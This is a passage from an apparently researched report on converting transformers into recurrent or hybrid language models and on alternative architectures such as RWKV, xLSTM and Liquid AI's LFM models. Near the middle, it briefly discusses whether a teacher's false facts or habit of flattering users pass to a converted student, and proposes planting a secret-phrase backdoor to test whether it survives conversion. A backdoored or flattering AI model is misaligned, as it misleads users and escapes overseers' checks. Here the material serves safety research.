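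The near tie in perplexity probably overstates how well the student matched the teacher, because the student's second training stage used ordinary text from the same collection as the test text, and the teacher had no such extra training. The gap was larger on Lambada, where the model must predict the last word of a passage. The student scored 32.7 and the teacher 42.1. The missing word appears earlier in about 80% of the passages, so a fixed-size state is a handicap. The student could generate up to 8.5 times as much text per second as the teacher at 16,000 tokens, but it was slower at 1,000.

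The cheapest large conversions produce variants of RWKV, a family of recurrent models from outside the large laboratories. *RADLADS* (Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues, 2025) converted Qwen2.5 transformers with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters and reports that quality stayed close to the original. Each conversion used 350 to 700 million tokens, less than 0.005% of the original model's training data, and the largest cost under $2,000. But when *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (Raje, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) tested one of the converted 7-billion-parameter models on finding planted facts, it succeeded in 0.1% of cases, compared with 100% for the original transformer.

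### Choosing the layers

A developer who keeps some attention must decide which layers will have it. There are about 94 million ways to choose nine layers out of 36. Hybrids trained from scratch do well with a regular pattern of attention layers, but a trained transformer already has its retrieval heads in particular layers, and MiniMax found them hard to move.

NVIDIA's Jet-Nemotron (2025) used a search method called PostNAS to find these layers. According to Li and colleagues, PostNAS trains one large network that contains the alternatives for every layer, then searches for the combination that does best on a particular task. This takes 50 billion tokens, many times more than Li and colleagues' own conversions.

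Li and colleagues start with a student that has only recurrent layers. They put back one attention layer at a time, retrain the student, and measure how close its predictions come to the teacher's. They then keep attention in the layers where it helps most. The table shows scores on RULER, the set of long-text tasks, for two Qwen2.5 models.

| Model | Teacher | A third of attention layers kept | A quarter kept |
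|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 87.4 | 69.5 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.5 | 91.1 | 85.8 |

The smaller model lost much more than the larger one, so results from small conversions may understate how well large ones work. Li and colleagues also trained a student with the layers that PostNAS had chosen for a Qwen2.5 model, and report that a student with their own choice of layers retrieved information better. This comparison tests only the choice of layers under their short training, not the finished Jet-Nemotron models.

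Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, object that scoring layers one at a time misses how they interact. Suppose two layers can both look up names in earlier text. Removing either one does little harm because the other still works, so both seem dispensable, but a model without either loses the ability. Lan and colleagues therefore give every layer both kinds of mixer and blend their outputs:

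H = α H_attention + (1 − α) H_recurrent

One way to choose which layers keep attention is to freeze all the weights and train only each layer's α, which sets the balance between its attention and recurrent outputs. All the α values are trained together on long texts with hidden passkeys. A penalty on their sum favours the recurrent output unless it differs too much from the original. The layers with the highest α then keep attention.

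This selection takes 20 million tokens. Lan and colleagues say the earlier one-at-a-time method takes 20 billion, while Li and colleagues themselves give 5 to 6 billion. The higher figure fits the published procedure better, since 36 training runs of 700 million tokens would total about 25 billion.

### Learning from the student's own text

A student model can match its teacher on existing text and still make mistakes when generating a long answer. One mistaken token changes the recurrent state, which affects every later token. Raje and colleagues found that students could drift into repetition or unrelated prose because they had never been trained to recover from their own mistakes.

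One conversion method adds a stage in which the student writes an answer and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each token. Converting Qwen3-4B into a 3:1 hybrid with Gated DeltaNet this way took three billion tokens, two billion of them written by the student. The hybrid found planted facts as reliably as the teacher in texts of up to 32,000 tokens. It scored 92.0 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, against the teacher's 96.4, but only 52.5 against 73.8 on harder competition problems from 2024.

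In a shorter comparison that used 400 million tokens for this stage, students trained on their own text scored 87.0 on MATH-500, while those trained on the teacher's text scored 80.0. The method therefore repairs damage from the conversion, but it relies on the teacher to evaluate nearly everything the student generates.

### Does the recurrent part do the work?

Some conversions replace full attention in every layer with a sliding window over the latest tokens and linear attention over the older ones. In *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods*, Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues (2025) switched these parts off one at a time in models converted with the LoLCATs method. The table shows how much of the original Mistral-7B's average score on six short tests the converted model kept.

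| Parts switched on | Share of the original score |
|---|---|
| Window and linear attention | 95.9% |
| Window only | 96.0% |
| Linear attention only | 51.0% |
| Neither | 50.4% |

The last figure is about what guessing would give on these multiple-choice tests. The linear part contributed almost nothing, although the window covered only 64 tokens. Published LoLCATs versions of Llama 3.1 8B behaved the same way. In a third model, Llama 3 8B, the linear part added about 2.5 percentage points.

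Benfeghoul and colleagues traced the problem to training that compares only the combined output of the window and the linear attention with the teacher's output. The window can produce most of this output, so the linear attention learns little. In a separate experiment, they trained linear attention alone to reproduce the teacher's attention, and the resulting model kept about 69% of the original score without any fine-tuning. Randomly switching off the window during training also made the linear attention useful.

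In *Sliding-Window Beats Linear Attention*, Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026) asked whether such conversions are worth the effort. They took unconverted transformers with 1.3 to 72 billion parameters and, without any training, restricted attention to a short window plus the first four tokens. Transformers tend to put unneeded attention on the first tokens and fail badly without them. They compared the results with published conversions that use linear attention, either alone or with a window. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B Instruct and a conversion to RWKV-7.

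| Test | Teacher | RWKV-7 student | 64-token window | 512-token window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six short tests | 73.7 | 72.3–72.8 | 73.0 | not reported |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.6 | 29.6 | 0.0 | 41.7 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 64.0 | 45.1 | 12.8 | 39.6 |
| Long-text tasks (RULER) | 98.6 | 10.9 | 4.0 | 22.7 |
| Scattered facts in 8,000 tokens (BABILong) | 62.2 | 48.4 | 31.5 | 43.6 |

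On the short tests, a window of 64 tokens is nearly as good as full attention, so a high score on them is not evidence that a recurrent layer works. The larger window had a higher average on the long-text tests, but the RWKV student scored higher on programming and BABILong, so its recurrent state must contribute something in this case. The paper's title holds for most of the averages but not for every task, and both approaches score far below the teacher on RULER. The window's short-test results for another model, QwQ-32B, also look doubtful because all six scores are identical to the teacher's.

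Neither critique tested hybrids that keep some full-attention layers, as nearly all the production models do. Raje and colleagues tested one based on Qwen3-4B, with full attention in every fourth layer. With 256-token attention windows in the other layers, the model scored 17.4 on MATH-500, compared with 92.0 for the version with Gated DeltaNet. However, they list the window version among conversions without distillation and mention no recovery training for it, so differences in training may explain some of the gap. The result still suggests that the recurrent layers in a well-trained hybrid contribute to its performance.

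### What the student inherits

Replacing the sequence mixer leaves most of the teacher's weights in place. In Apple's experiment, the Mamba parts added only 73 million parameters to a linear-attention model of 1,014 million. Later training can change the copied weights, but it usually trains the student to match the teacher's predictions. If the teacher has learned a false fact or a habit of flattering users, conversion does nothing specific to remove it. A company that used Qwen2.5-72B and its RWKV conversion to check each other would have two architectures, but most of the second model's knowledge would come from the first.

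Conversion creates new failures, including losses in retrieval and mathematics. If a student keeps the teacher's errors and adds some of its own, its errors correlate less with the teacher's, but it offers no extra protection.

The same architecture can be much more independent if its weights have a different origin.

| Origin of the model | Starting weights | What it learns from another model | Example |
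|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion | Mostly a transformer's | Usually the teacher's token probabilities, often also its internal vectors | RWKV versions of Qwen2.5 |
| Training from scratch with generated text | Random | Whatever appears in text the other model wrote | Nemotron 3 Nano |
| Training from scratch without generated text | Random | Nothing directly | Mamba-2 in its 2024 comparison with Pythia |

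Generated text can pass on only the errors that appear in it and survive filtering. Nemotron 3 Nano also trains on data from other sources, which can correct those errors. A converted model instead starts with the teacher's internal features, including any that rarely affect the teacher's answers.

Some conversions fall between these cases. Apple's second stage used ordinary text, so it did not train the student to repeat the teacher's mistakes, but the student still started from the teacher's weights. In a later experiment, Wang and colleagues took the starting weights from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and used a 70-billion-parameter one as the teacher, so the student could inherit faults from both.

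The benchmark scores in these experiments don't show how many errors the teacher and student share. On the 500 questions of MATH-500, Raje and colleagues' scores correspond to 18 wrong answers for the teacher and 40 for the student. The student might repeat all 18 of the teacher's errors or none. If the errors were independent, the two would share about one or two.

The benchmarks also measure little about unsafe behaviour; the closest is TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. In the experiment with the larger teacher, the original eight-billion-parameter model scored 42.7, and Wang and colleagues' two students scored 40.0 and 40.3. After preference training, the students scored 46.1 and 50.2. Replacing half of the attention layers changed the average score less than ordinary post-training did, though individual answers can change without changing the average.

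To test directly whether a backdoor survives conversion, researchers could train a transformer to give a harmful response to a secret phrase, convert the model, and check whether the phrase still triggers the response. For ordinary errors, they could compare Pythia with two models of similar size: Apple's conversion of it and a Mamba-2 model trained from scratch on Pythia's dataset. If the conversion shared many more wrong answers with Pythia than the Mamba-2 model did, most of the additional shared errors would probably come from inheriting Pythia's weights and learning to imitate it, since all three models have learned from much the same data.

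## RWKV, xLSTM and Liquid AI: alternatives developed outside the large laboratories

Most of the knowledge in the RWKV versions of Qwen came from a transformer, but the RWKV project also trains models from random weights. It has published its own designs since 2021 without joining a large developer. The Austrian company NXAI, with a design called xLSTM, and the American start-up Liquid AI have also kept separate lines of models.

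### RWKV

Bo Peng, who publishes as BlinkDL, released the first RWKV code in August 2021, more than two years before Mamba. The name stands for receptance, weight, key and value, the main quantities in the layer. The weight sets how quickly past information decays, and the receptance controls how much of it the layer lets through. RWKV models alternate two kinds of layers, as transformers do. Time-mixing layers move information between tokens, and channel-mixing layers are a variant of the transformer's feed-forward layers.

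The design has gradually come close to those of larger companies. According to RWKV's own history, version 5 gave each head a state of 64 by 64 numbers, version 6 made the decay depend on the current token, and version 7 added a general form of the delta rule. In the notation used for Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), the RWKV-7 update is:

S_t = S_(t-1) (Diag(a_t) − e_t (β_t ⊙ e_t)^T) + v_t k_t^T

The layer erases the value stored under the key e_t and writes the new value under a second key, k_t. The vector β_t sets a separate erasing strength for each channel. Moonshot's KDA, published seven months later, uses the same key for both operations and a single erasing strength for all channels.

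The more general rule matters for tasks that require tracking changes. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the model can recognise every regular language, meaning any pattern that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check. A related task is to follow five cups through a long series of swaps. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is correct, no transformer can do this in a single pass for series of every length. This strengthens the case for RWKV as a backup, since pure Mamba had no such advantage over attention in AI21's tests. In practice the advantage is smaller, because a transformer can write down where the cups are after each swap.

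RWKV has no commercial owner. In September 2023 it joined the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Sponsors such as Stability AI and EleutherAI have donated computing power. Its largest models have stayed at about 14 billion parameters since 2023. RWKV (2024) announced a version-6 model of that size, and the European Open Source AI Index's *RWKV* entry lists a version-7 model with 13.3 billion parameters from November 2025.

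In August 2026 the RWKV project released a 7.2-billion-parameter model that it describes as attention-free. The model has 32 layers with 64 heads each, and each head keeps a 64 × 64 matrix, so the full state holds about 8.4 million numbers. A transformer with 32 layers and eight key-value heads of size 128 would hold as many numbers in its cache after 128 tokens. RWKV claims that its models answer as well as transformers, but says they are very sensitive to the format of the prompt and do worse on tasks that require looking back at earlier text.

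### xLSTM

xLSTM extends the long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network that Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. An LSTM controls what enters its memory with gates, which are numbers it computes from the input. The function that produces the original gates cannot exceed 1. As *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains, xLSTM replaces that function with an exponential one. The layer then divides what it reads from memory by the total weight of everything it has stored.

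The exponential gate makes it easier to correct an old entry. Suppose the memory holds an account balance of 3 with weight 1, and a correction to 5 arrives. If the new weight could be at most 1, the weighted average would be at most 4. An exponential gate with a score of 3 gives the correction a weight of e³, or about 20, so the average becomes 4.9. One type of xLSTM layer, the mLSTM, keeps a table of numbers in each head and updates it by

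S_t = f_t S_(t-1) + i_t v_t k_t^T

where f_t is the decay and i_t the exponential gate. Apart from i_t and the division by total weight, this is the Mamba-2 formula.

*xLSTM 7B* (2025) describes the largest documented xLSTM language model. Its developers report that it performs comparably to other models with about seven billion parameters and generates text faster than models based on Llama or Mamba. NXAI's newer releases are far smaller and forecast time series, such as electricity use or sensor readings. The first, TiRex, has 35 million parameters. *TiRex-2* (2026) adds the ability to forecast several related variables at once. It uses 38.4 million parameters for a single variable and an additional 44.1 million for several.

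In an August 2026 interview with Kurier, *KI-Professor Hochreiter*, Hochreiter said he had wanted €60 million to €100 million for his university institute in Linz. He did not get it, so he helped found NXAI, which put €20 million into computing power and was now looking for another €50 million. American investors had told him he should be asking for ten times as much. He said that members of his staff had left for Meta, Amazon and Google, and that Google was assembling a team of 50 to rebuild and improve on NXAI's work. If he is right about that team, Google may absorb the technique without buying the company.

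### Liquid AI

Liquid AI, a spin-off from MIT, presented its first models in 2024 as a departure from the transformer. SD Times' *MIT startup Liquid AI releases its first series of generative AI models* lists three sizes, the largest being a mixture of experts with 40.3 billion parameters. Liquid said it had built the models from units based on the theory of dynamical systems and signal processing. It did not release the weights, so outsiders could not inspect the layers.

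The next generation, LFM2, came out in July 2025 with open weights, and it contains ordinary softmax attention. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM2* calls the architecture a new hybrid. The 1.2-billion-parameter version has six attention layers and ten layers that use a gated short convolution:

y_t = c_t ⊙ (w_0 ⊙ u_t + w_1 ⊙ u_(t-1) + w_2 ⊙ u_(t-2)), where u_t = b_t ⊙ x_t

The layer computes x_t and the two gates, b_t and c_t, from the current token's vector. The weights w_0, w_1 and w_2 are the same at every position. With three weights, each convolution reads only the current token and the two before it. Ten convolutions in a row can carry information forward by at most 20 tokens, so anything from further back has to pass through attention.

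Liquid found this layout with an automated search that measured candidate designs on real devices. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) states that once a few attention layers handle long-range retrieval, the short convolution is enough, and adding state-space or linear-attention layers brought no further benefit. This agrees with AI21's finding that a better recurrent layer can matter less when the model also has attention layers, although Liquid was looking for small models that run well on phones and laptops. At 32,768 tokens and two bytes per number, the 1.2-billion-parameter model needs a 384 MB cache, compared with 1 GB if all 16 layers used attention.

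Measured by the share of layers that use attention, Liquid has moved towards the transformer. Attention makes up 37.5% of the layers in this LFM2 model, against 25% in Qwen3-Next and 12.5% in Jamba. Liquid AI still contrasted LFM2 with "traditional transformer-based models" in its press release.

Liquid AI is better funded than RWKV and xLSTM, with a $250 million investment round, according to BriefGlance's *Mercedes-Benz Bets on Privacy with On-Device AI for North America* (2026). It also releases models quickly. Its *News and Updates* lists a 24-billion-parameter model on 13 October 2026 and a new generation, LFM3, two weeks later. ASCII.jp's *スマホで動くローカルAIが進化、ツール操作で大型モデル超えも Liquid AI「LFM3」発表* gives Liquid's own results for the 1.7-billion-parameter text model, which takes up about 1 GB when compressed to four bits per parameter.

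| Test | LFM3-1.7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Calling software tools (BFCL V4) | 71.4 | 62.8 |
| Operating a web browser (WebArena-Verified) | 38.4 | 28.9 |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 63.4 | 80.4 |
| Long-text tasks (RULER, 128,000 tokens) | 65.6 | 87.1 |

Liquid's model did better than the Qwen model at tool use with less than a fifth as many parameters, but much worse on science and long texts. The Qwen model is itself a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet layers, so the results do not compare Liquid's design with a transformer. ASCII.jp does not describe LFM3's layers.

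### What they share with other developers

The three projects differ most in whether they use attention. At the other levels they have a good deal in common with mainstream developers.

| Level | RWKV-7 | xLSTM | LFM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence mixer | Recurrent layers only | Recurrent layers only in xLSTM 7B; attention between variables in TiRex-2 | Short convolutions and softmax attention |
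| Remainder of the network | A variant of feed-forward layers; its own tokenizer | Feed-forward layers | Feed-forward layers; mixture of experts in larger models |
| Training data | Web text, code, synthetic and chat data | Web text; for TiRex-2, time series | Web and licensed text |
| Training methods | Pretraining that includes instructions and reasoning | Pretraining; distillation in some hybrids | Distillation, fine-tuning and preference training |
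| Software and chips | PyTorch and NVIDIA's CUDA; other programs for running it | PyTorch and JAX | Standard software; tuning for phone and laptop chips |
| Organisation | Open community | University group and start-up | Start-up |

RWKV's developers fine-tuned its 2023 chat model, Raven, on public datasets such as Alpaca and ShareGPT, which contain text generated by OpenAI's transformers. The training data for the August 2026 model include synthetic, chat and reasoning examples, but the model card does not identify the models that generated the synthetic ones. The European Open Source AI Index notes that the project names some datasets without explaining how it used them. An RWKV model could therefore contain errors learned from transformers even if it has never had an attention layer.

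Liquid AI's *LFM2-1.2B* model card lists an earlier Liquid model, LFM1-7B, as the teacher for distillation. LFM2 therefore depends less on other companies than a conversion of Qwen or Llama would, though Liquid does not name its text sources. According to the *LFM2.5-1.2B-Base* model card, an updated model with the same layers was trained on 28 trillion tokens, almost twice as many as Qwen3-Next.

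Some xLSTM research now also converts existing models, which takes less compute than training from scratch. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) covers hybrids that learn from another model. TiRex-2 learns from numerical series, so it can reuse little from language models. It uses attention to relate different variables, such as temperature and electricity demand, while recurrent layers carry information through time.

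All of the projects benefit from software that others built for transformers. RWKV's August model runs in vLLM and SGLang, and its training code uses PyTorch on NVIDIA chips. Volunteers have written programs that run RWKV on CPUs and on AMD and Intel GPUs. A fault in NVIDIA's hardware would not affect people who run the model on those chips, although it could already have affected training.

### Where these models are in use

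Forecasting is the clearest case of a recurrent design doing well on its merits. A factory sensor produces readings continuously, which suits a model whose work per reading stays constant. NXAI reports that its recurrent model TiRex-2 beat Amazon's Chronos-2, a transformer, on the forecasting benchmark GIFT-Eval when both had a matched training corpus. This is good evidence for the architecture, but it comes from the model's developer, and models trained on matching data can also share errors from that data.

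In Industriemagazin's *NXAI mit Zeitreihen-Modell auf xLSTM-Basis*, Hochreiter describes work on predicting battery charge for carmakers, improving the flow of materials in warehouses and checking welds. The article names no customers, so it is hard to judge how far these uses have gone beyond development.

RWKV may have reached far more machines. In September 2024 its developers announced that a program for running RWKV was on every Windows 10 and 11 computer, and RWKV's *Sitemap* gives the total as 1.5 billion systems. These are the project's own claims, and a program file being on a computer does not show that anyone uses it.

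Liquid has the best-documented deployment in speech. Mercedes-Benz planned to put Liquid's models in the voice assistant of its North American cars in the second half of 2026, so that the assistant would work without a connection to a data centre. Liquid announced on its news page on 5 November that the system was in production. LFM2 and its successor LFM2.5 both contain attention, so if the cars use either one, the deployment is not a success for attention-free models.

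A larger company, France's Mistral AI, also tried an attention-free model and withdrew it. *Codestral Mamba* (2024) presented a programming model with 7.3 billion parameters, designed with help from Mamba's inventors, Gu and Dao. Mistral reported that the model performed on par with the best transformers, and it tested the model's retrieval on texts of up to 256,000 tokens. The company offered the model on its own platform alongside the larger Codestral 22B, which Data Phoenix's *Mistral AI unveiled two new purpose-specific models* describes as a traditional transformer.

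According to the *Codestral Mamba 7B* (2024) page, Mistral AI retired the model on 6 June 2025, less than 11 months after its launch, and named Codestral as the replacement. No other coding model in the list Mistral published in mid-2026 has Mamba in its name, so the model seems to have had no direct successor. Mistral offered it for research and gives no reason for retiring it, so the retirement alone is weak evidence that the architecture failed.

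### Survival and scale

The table compares each project's models with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token.

| Model | Parameters (active) | K3's total is larger by | K3's active part is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWKV-7, November 2025 | 13.3B (all) | 211 times | 8 times |
| xLSTM 7B, March 2025 | 7B (all) | 400 times | 15 times |
| LFM2.5-24B-A2B, October 2026 | 24B (about 2B) | 117 times | about 50 times |

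Active parameters better reflect the computation per token, and by that measure RWKV is the closest to K3, though the gap has widened. In 2023 a 14-billion-parameter RWKV model was not much smaller than many open transformers, but the project has not exceeded that size since. Liquid released a 40.3-billion-parameter model in 2024 and a smaller one, with 24 billion parameters, two years later.

These models are small partly because of limited funding, so their size is little evidence of how well the designs would work in a larger model. K3 uses a close relative of RWKV-7's layer in three-quarters of its network, but uses attention in the rest. MiniMax's larger pure linear models had trouble retrieving exact details, which is a reason to doubt that a pure recurrent model would do well at K3's size. No one has published a test of RWKV or xLSTM at anything like that scale.

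RWKV has at least survived, producing new versions for five years on donated computing power, while AI21, once worth $1.4 billion, has stopped selling its models. Peng has also kept RWKV's main models purely recurrent, a difference that a company would probably remove. According to the project's history, which he warns is AI-written and may contain errors, he devised a mechanism in an early version that let the model copy words directly from earlier text, but left it out of the main models to see how far recurrence alone could go.

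RWKV's layer is also hard to reuse in other models. In a copy of the project's documentation, Ecosyste.ms' *rwkv-lm*, Peng writes that there is no good simple "RWKV-7 layer", because the results depend on starting values and learning rates chosen for the whole model. A developer who takes only the layer can expect worse performance. This helps keep RWKV a separate architecture, but it also gives larger companies a reason to choose KDA or Gated DeltaNet.

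For general language models, the less optimistic reading fits the record better. RWKV and xLSTM have stayed small, and Liquid AI, which has the most money and the clearest commercial success, adopted attention. RWKV could serve as a second check on tasks that a 13-billion-parameter model can do, but it could not replace K3. The August model would need more testing before even that use, since its card reports no evaluation of safety or factual accuracy. Forecasting is different because the leading models are small enough for NXAI to compete with them. A factory could run TiRex-2 beside a transformer today and compare their predictions, with little loss of quality in either.

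## Why developers take over the layer and not the whole system

RWKV and xLSTM 7B are still complete alternatives to the transformer, but both are small. Most developers of larger models instead fitted a recurrent layer into a system they already had. The table compares the main cases. Its fourth column uses the six levels at which two AI systems can differ, from the sequence mixer to the organisation.

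| Layer | Who adopted it | Layer ratio | Levels that changed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | AI21 (Jamba) | 7:1 | Sequence mixer | AI21 stopped selling models in 2026 |
| Mamba-2 | NVIDIA (Nemotron) | 3.8:1 to 8.8:1 | Sequence mixer, some software | NVIDIA kept the layer in Nemotron 3 and added mixtures of experts |
| Gated DeltaNet | Alibaba (Qwen) | 3:1 | Sequence mixer, parts of the remaining network, some software | Alibaba moved it into the main series |
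| KDA | Moonshot (Kimi), then Z.ai and Yandex | About 3:1 | Sequence mixer, parts of the remaining network, some software | Moonshot scaled it up to 2.8 trillion parameters |
| Lightning Attention | MiniMax | 7:1 | Sequence mixer, much of the software | MiniMax returned to full attention, then chose sparse attention |
| Short convolutions | Liquid AI (LFM2) | 10 convolution layers to 6 attention layers | Sequence mixer | Liquid kept the layout in an updated model |
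| Various recurrent layers | Researchers who convert transformers | From 1:1 to no attention | Sequence mixer | Most of these models stayed in research |

Every company in the table kept softmax attention in some layers and kept the transformer's feed-forward layers. They also relied heavily on training methods developed for transformers.

AI21 and Alibaba took their layers from published research, but Moonshot developed KDA itself, and Zhong Yiran brought years of work on linear attention to MiniMax. Moonshot and MiniMax both had the expertise to build a complete system around a new layer. MiniMax at first hoped to do without full attention, but it also ended up with a hybrid. Developers therefore cannot be taking only the layer mainly because they lack access to the inventors' knowledge.

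### An interchangeable part

A sequence mixer takes in one vector per token and returns one vector per token. If the returned vectors have the right width, the rest of the network can use them, however the layer computed them. For example, in a network whose vectors have 4,096 entries, an attention layer and a Mamba-2 layer both take a 1,000-token text as a table of 1,000 by 4,096 numbers and return a table of the same size. A developer who replaces one with the other still has to train the network with the new layer in place.

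Attention and recurrent layers have more in common than the size of their inputs. *Multi-Mixer Models* (Li, Trockman and colleagues, 2026) describes Oryx, an experimental design from Google Research that can switch between the two in the middle of a text. Each Oryx layer computes one set of keys and values and uses it to update both a KV cache and a recurrent state, so the model can read from either one for any token. The two modes share more than 90% of their parameters, including the feed-forward layers. Each mode has its own queries because sharing them made results worse.

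During training, Oryx processes text in chunks of, for example, 128 tokens, using attention for about a quarter of the chunks, chosen at random, and the recurrent mode for the rest. In models with 1.4 billion parameters, both modes beat separately trained models of the same size by at least 0.7 points on average. On retrieval tests, Oryx came close to a transformer while using attention for fewer than 10% of the tokens. In the smallest models, with 130 million parameters, the Gated DeltaNet mode averaged 42.2, compared with 43.7 for an ordinary Gated DeltaNet model. Oryx has to keep the full KV cache as long as it may switch back to attention, so it saves computation more than memory.

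These results are discouraging for architectural diversity as a hedge, because if two mechanisms can work from the same keys and values, an error in those keys and values can affect both.

A new layer may not work well even if its width matches the model's. AI21 had to stabilise Jamba's Mamba layers, and RWKV's layer is hard to reuse in other models. Serving software may need changes too.

### Reusing what is already paid for

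A large developer has already paid for its training data, its post-training methods and the software that serves its users. It can reuse nearly all of this in a hybrid. Alibaba trained Qwen3-Next on part of Qwen3's corpus, and NVIDIA trained its hybrids with software it had written for transformers. A developer who replaced the whole system would have to pay for them again, with no guarantee of a better model.

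Changing fewer parts also makes success more likely. If a developer replaces six parts of its stack, and each replacement has an independent 90% chance of working well, the chance that all six work is 0.9^6, or about 53%, compared with 90% for replacing only one. If the system then performs badly, engineers also have many more places to look for the cause.

Changing even one part of a model can add compute and engineering work. Interconnects reports that Olmo Hybrid was about twice as efficient in pretraining as the transformer Olmo 3, but its developers did not get the expected gain in reinforcement learning. The vLLM code for the new layers was less mature than the code for attention, and the model's scores fell sharply unless the team switched off two features that speed up generation. Without those features, reinforcement learning took more compute for the hybrid than for the transformer.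 Interconnects estimated that the tools would need another three to six months of work.

Open code also made layers such as Mamba and KDA easy to try. A complete system is harder to share because much of its value lies in data, unpublished training settings and experienced staff.

### The hardware lottery

The available chips also influence which ideas succeed, whether or not they are the best ones. Hooker named this effect in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), and her main example is the deep neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time were poor at the large matrix multiplications these networks need. Deep networks succeeded only after researchers began training them on graphics chips designed for video games and animation.

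Capsule networks, a design for image recognition, used unusual operations that ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on graphics chips and other AI hardware. Hooker estimates that a new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, so manufacturers have little reason to build one for an unproven idea. She concludes that specialised chips make it far more costly to depart from accepted building blocks.

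Her argument explains quite well which recurrent layers did best. In NVIDIA's 2024 study, Mamba-2, which makes better use of matrix multiplication, trained almost three times as fast as the original Mamba. Her argument also helps explain why developers leave the rest of the network alone. Feed-forward layers consist mostly of matrix multiplications, so a hybrid that keeps them still does much of its computation in a form chips already handle well.

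A newer layer, M2RNN, had to overcome a more serious mismatch with the hardware. Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M2RNN*, returned to an older kind of recurrence, which applies a non-linear function to the state at every token:

Z_t = tanh(H_(t-1) W + k_t v_t^T)

H_t = f_t H_(t-1) + (1 − f_t) Z_t

H_t is the state, W is a learned table that stays the same for every token, and f_t sets how much of the old state the layer keeps. The function tanh squeezes every number to between −1 and 1. Because of tanh, the software has to process the tokens one at a time, in order, whereas for Mamba-2 it can merge many steps into one large calculation.

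In return, the layer is better at tracking changes. Mishra and colleagues trained several models to follow three objects through sequences of 128 rearrangements. M2RNN was still at least 99.5% accurate on sequences of 512, while a version of Gated DeltaNet never learned the task.

Earlier software for non-linear layers filled the chip's matrix units by processing 16 texts together. If only four texts fit in memory, 75% of the recurrent computation was wasted. M2RNN avoids this because its state is a matrix, so each step for a single text is already a matrix multiplication of a suitable size. The layer is still slow, so Mishra and colleagues also tried using it just once, in place of one recurrent layer in an existing hybrid. They report that this improved accuracy about as much as using it throughout, and that training speed was within 6% of the Gated DeltaNet hybrid's.

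M2RNN replaces attention in an otherwise familiar network, and its main language-modelling results come from hybrids. Oryx has attention built into every layer. Researchers now design new layers for hybrids from the start, so developers can absorb them into mainstream models before anyone has built a complete alternative.

Hardware is a weaker explanation for why hybrids keep attention, because a fixed-size state loses exact details on any chip. MiniMax dropped Lightning Attention because the hybrid had shown weaknesses in reasoning, even though Lightning Attention ran faster than softmax attention on the company's hardware.

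### Hybrids between technology generations

Other industries have also combined old and new technologies. In *Intergenerational Hybrids*, Nathan Furr and Daniel Snow (2015) studied companies that made carburettors, which mix fuel with air in petrol engines, when electronic fuel injection threatened to replace carburettors. Some of the companies combined the two technologies in one product. Furr and Snow found that knowledge of the new technology improved these companies' existing products, which they call a spillback. They also found that companies with better hybrids later made better fuel-injection products, which they call a spillforward.

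Their follow-up study, *Technology Counteroffensive Strategies*, covers 1979 to 1992 and finds that hybrids and improved carburettors only delayed the change. INSEAD Knowledge's *Technology Counter-Offensive! Fight Back Against Disruption* puts the slowdown at about 25%, or one year. Companies that made hybrids were more likely to survive and switch successfully, but their traditional carburettors improved more slowly, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding of spillbacks.

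Several AI developers used hybrids to learn about a new technology. Alibaba and Moonshot each released a mid-sized hybrid and put its recurrent layer into a much larger model within a year. MiniMax also had a spillback, where work on a hybrid benefits the older technology. CISPO, the training method it developed for its hybrid M1, also improved an ordinary Qwen transformer. A spillforward would require a large developer to move from hybrids to purely recurrent models, and none is known to have done so.

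Suarez, Utterback and colleagues (2018), in *The hybrid trap*, draw a much less favourable lesson from the car industry. Drawing on the US market from the mid-1990s to 2015, they argue that petrol-electric hybrids gave established carmakers a false sense of security. That gave Tesla, which made only electric cars, time to build a brand and a charging network. If the same held for language models, a newcomer committed to recurrent layers alone should have overtaken the companies that mix them with attention. RWKV has made that commitment but has stayed small, and AI21, itself a start-up, chose a hybrid.

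The comparison with cars is imperfect because a hybrid car carries extra weight to have two power sources that do much the same job, whereas the attention layers in a hybrid language model retrieve details that the recurrent layers lose. Intel's P6 processor, which Furr discusses in INSEAD Knowledge's *Hybrid Technologies*, may be a better comparison. In 1995 Intel combined its own complex chip design with features of a simpler and faster rival, and Furr writes that most computers still use the resulting technology. If language models develop in the same way, hybrids will last rather than just being a step towards purely recurrent models.

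It is too early to tell which comparison will hold. *Blocking and Bridging*, a study of when such hybrids help or hinder a transition, finds that a company has to introduce its hybrid early whether it wants to delay the new technology or prepare for it. Jamba came out about four months after Mamba, which is consistent with either aim.

### Do successful alternatives usually end up inside other systems?

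The cases suggest that established developers tend to absorb successful alternatives. But if success means use in a large commercial model, this is partly true by definition, because most companies that make such models already have an established stack. A fair test needs a separate measure of success, such as outperforming attention in a matched comparison.

Gated DeltaNet and KDA pass that test, at least in hybrids, and large developers absorbed them. Lightning Attention also did well in MiniMax's early comparisons, but the company kept it for less than a year. TiRex-2 beat a transformer at forecasting but is still a separate product. The claim therefore describes general-purpose language models since 2024 fairly well, but it is not a rule about new architectures.

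The sample is also biased, because a new layer attracts attention when a well-known company uses it, while companies rarely publish layers that failed in internal tests. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* included 102 models by 5 September 2026, at least 12 of them hybrids from NVIDIA, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. It includes xLSTM 7B but neither RWKV nor Jamba, so even a broad collection can miss relevant cases.

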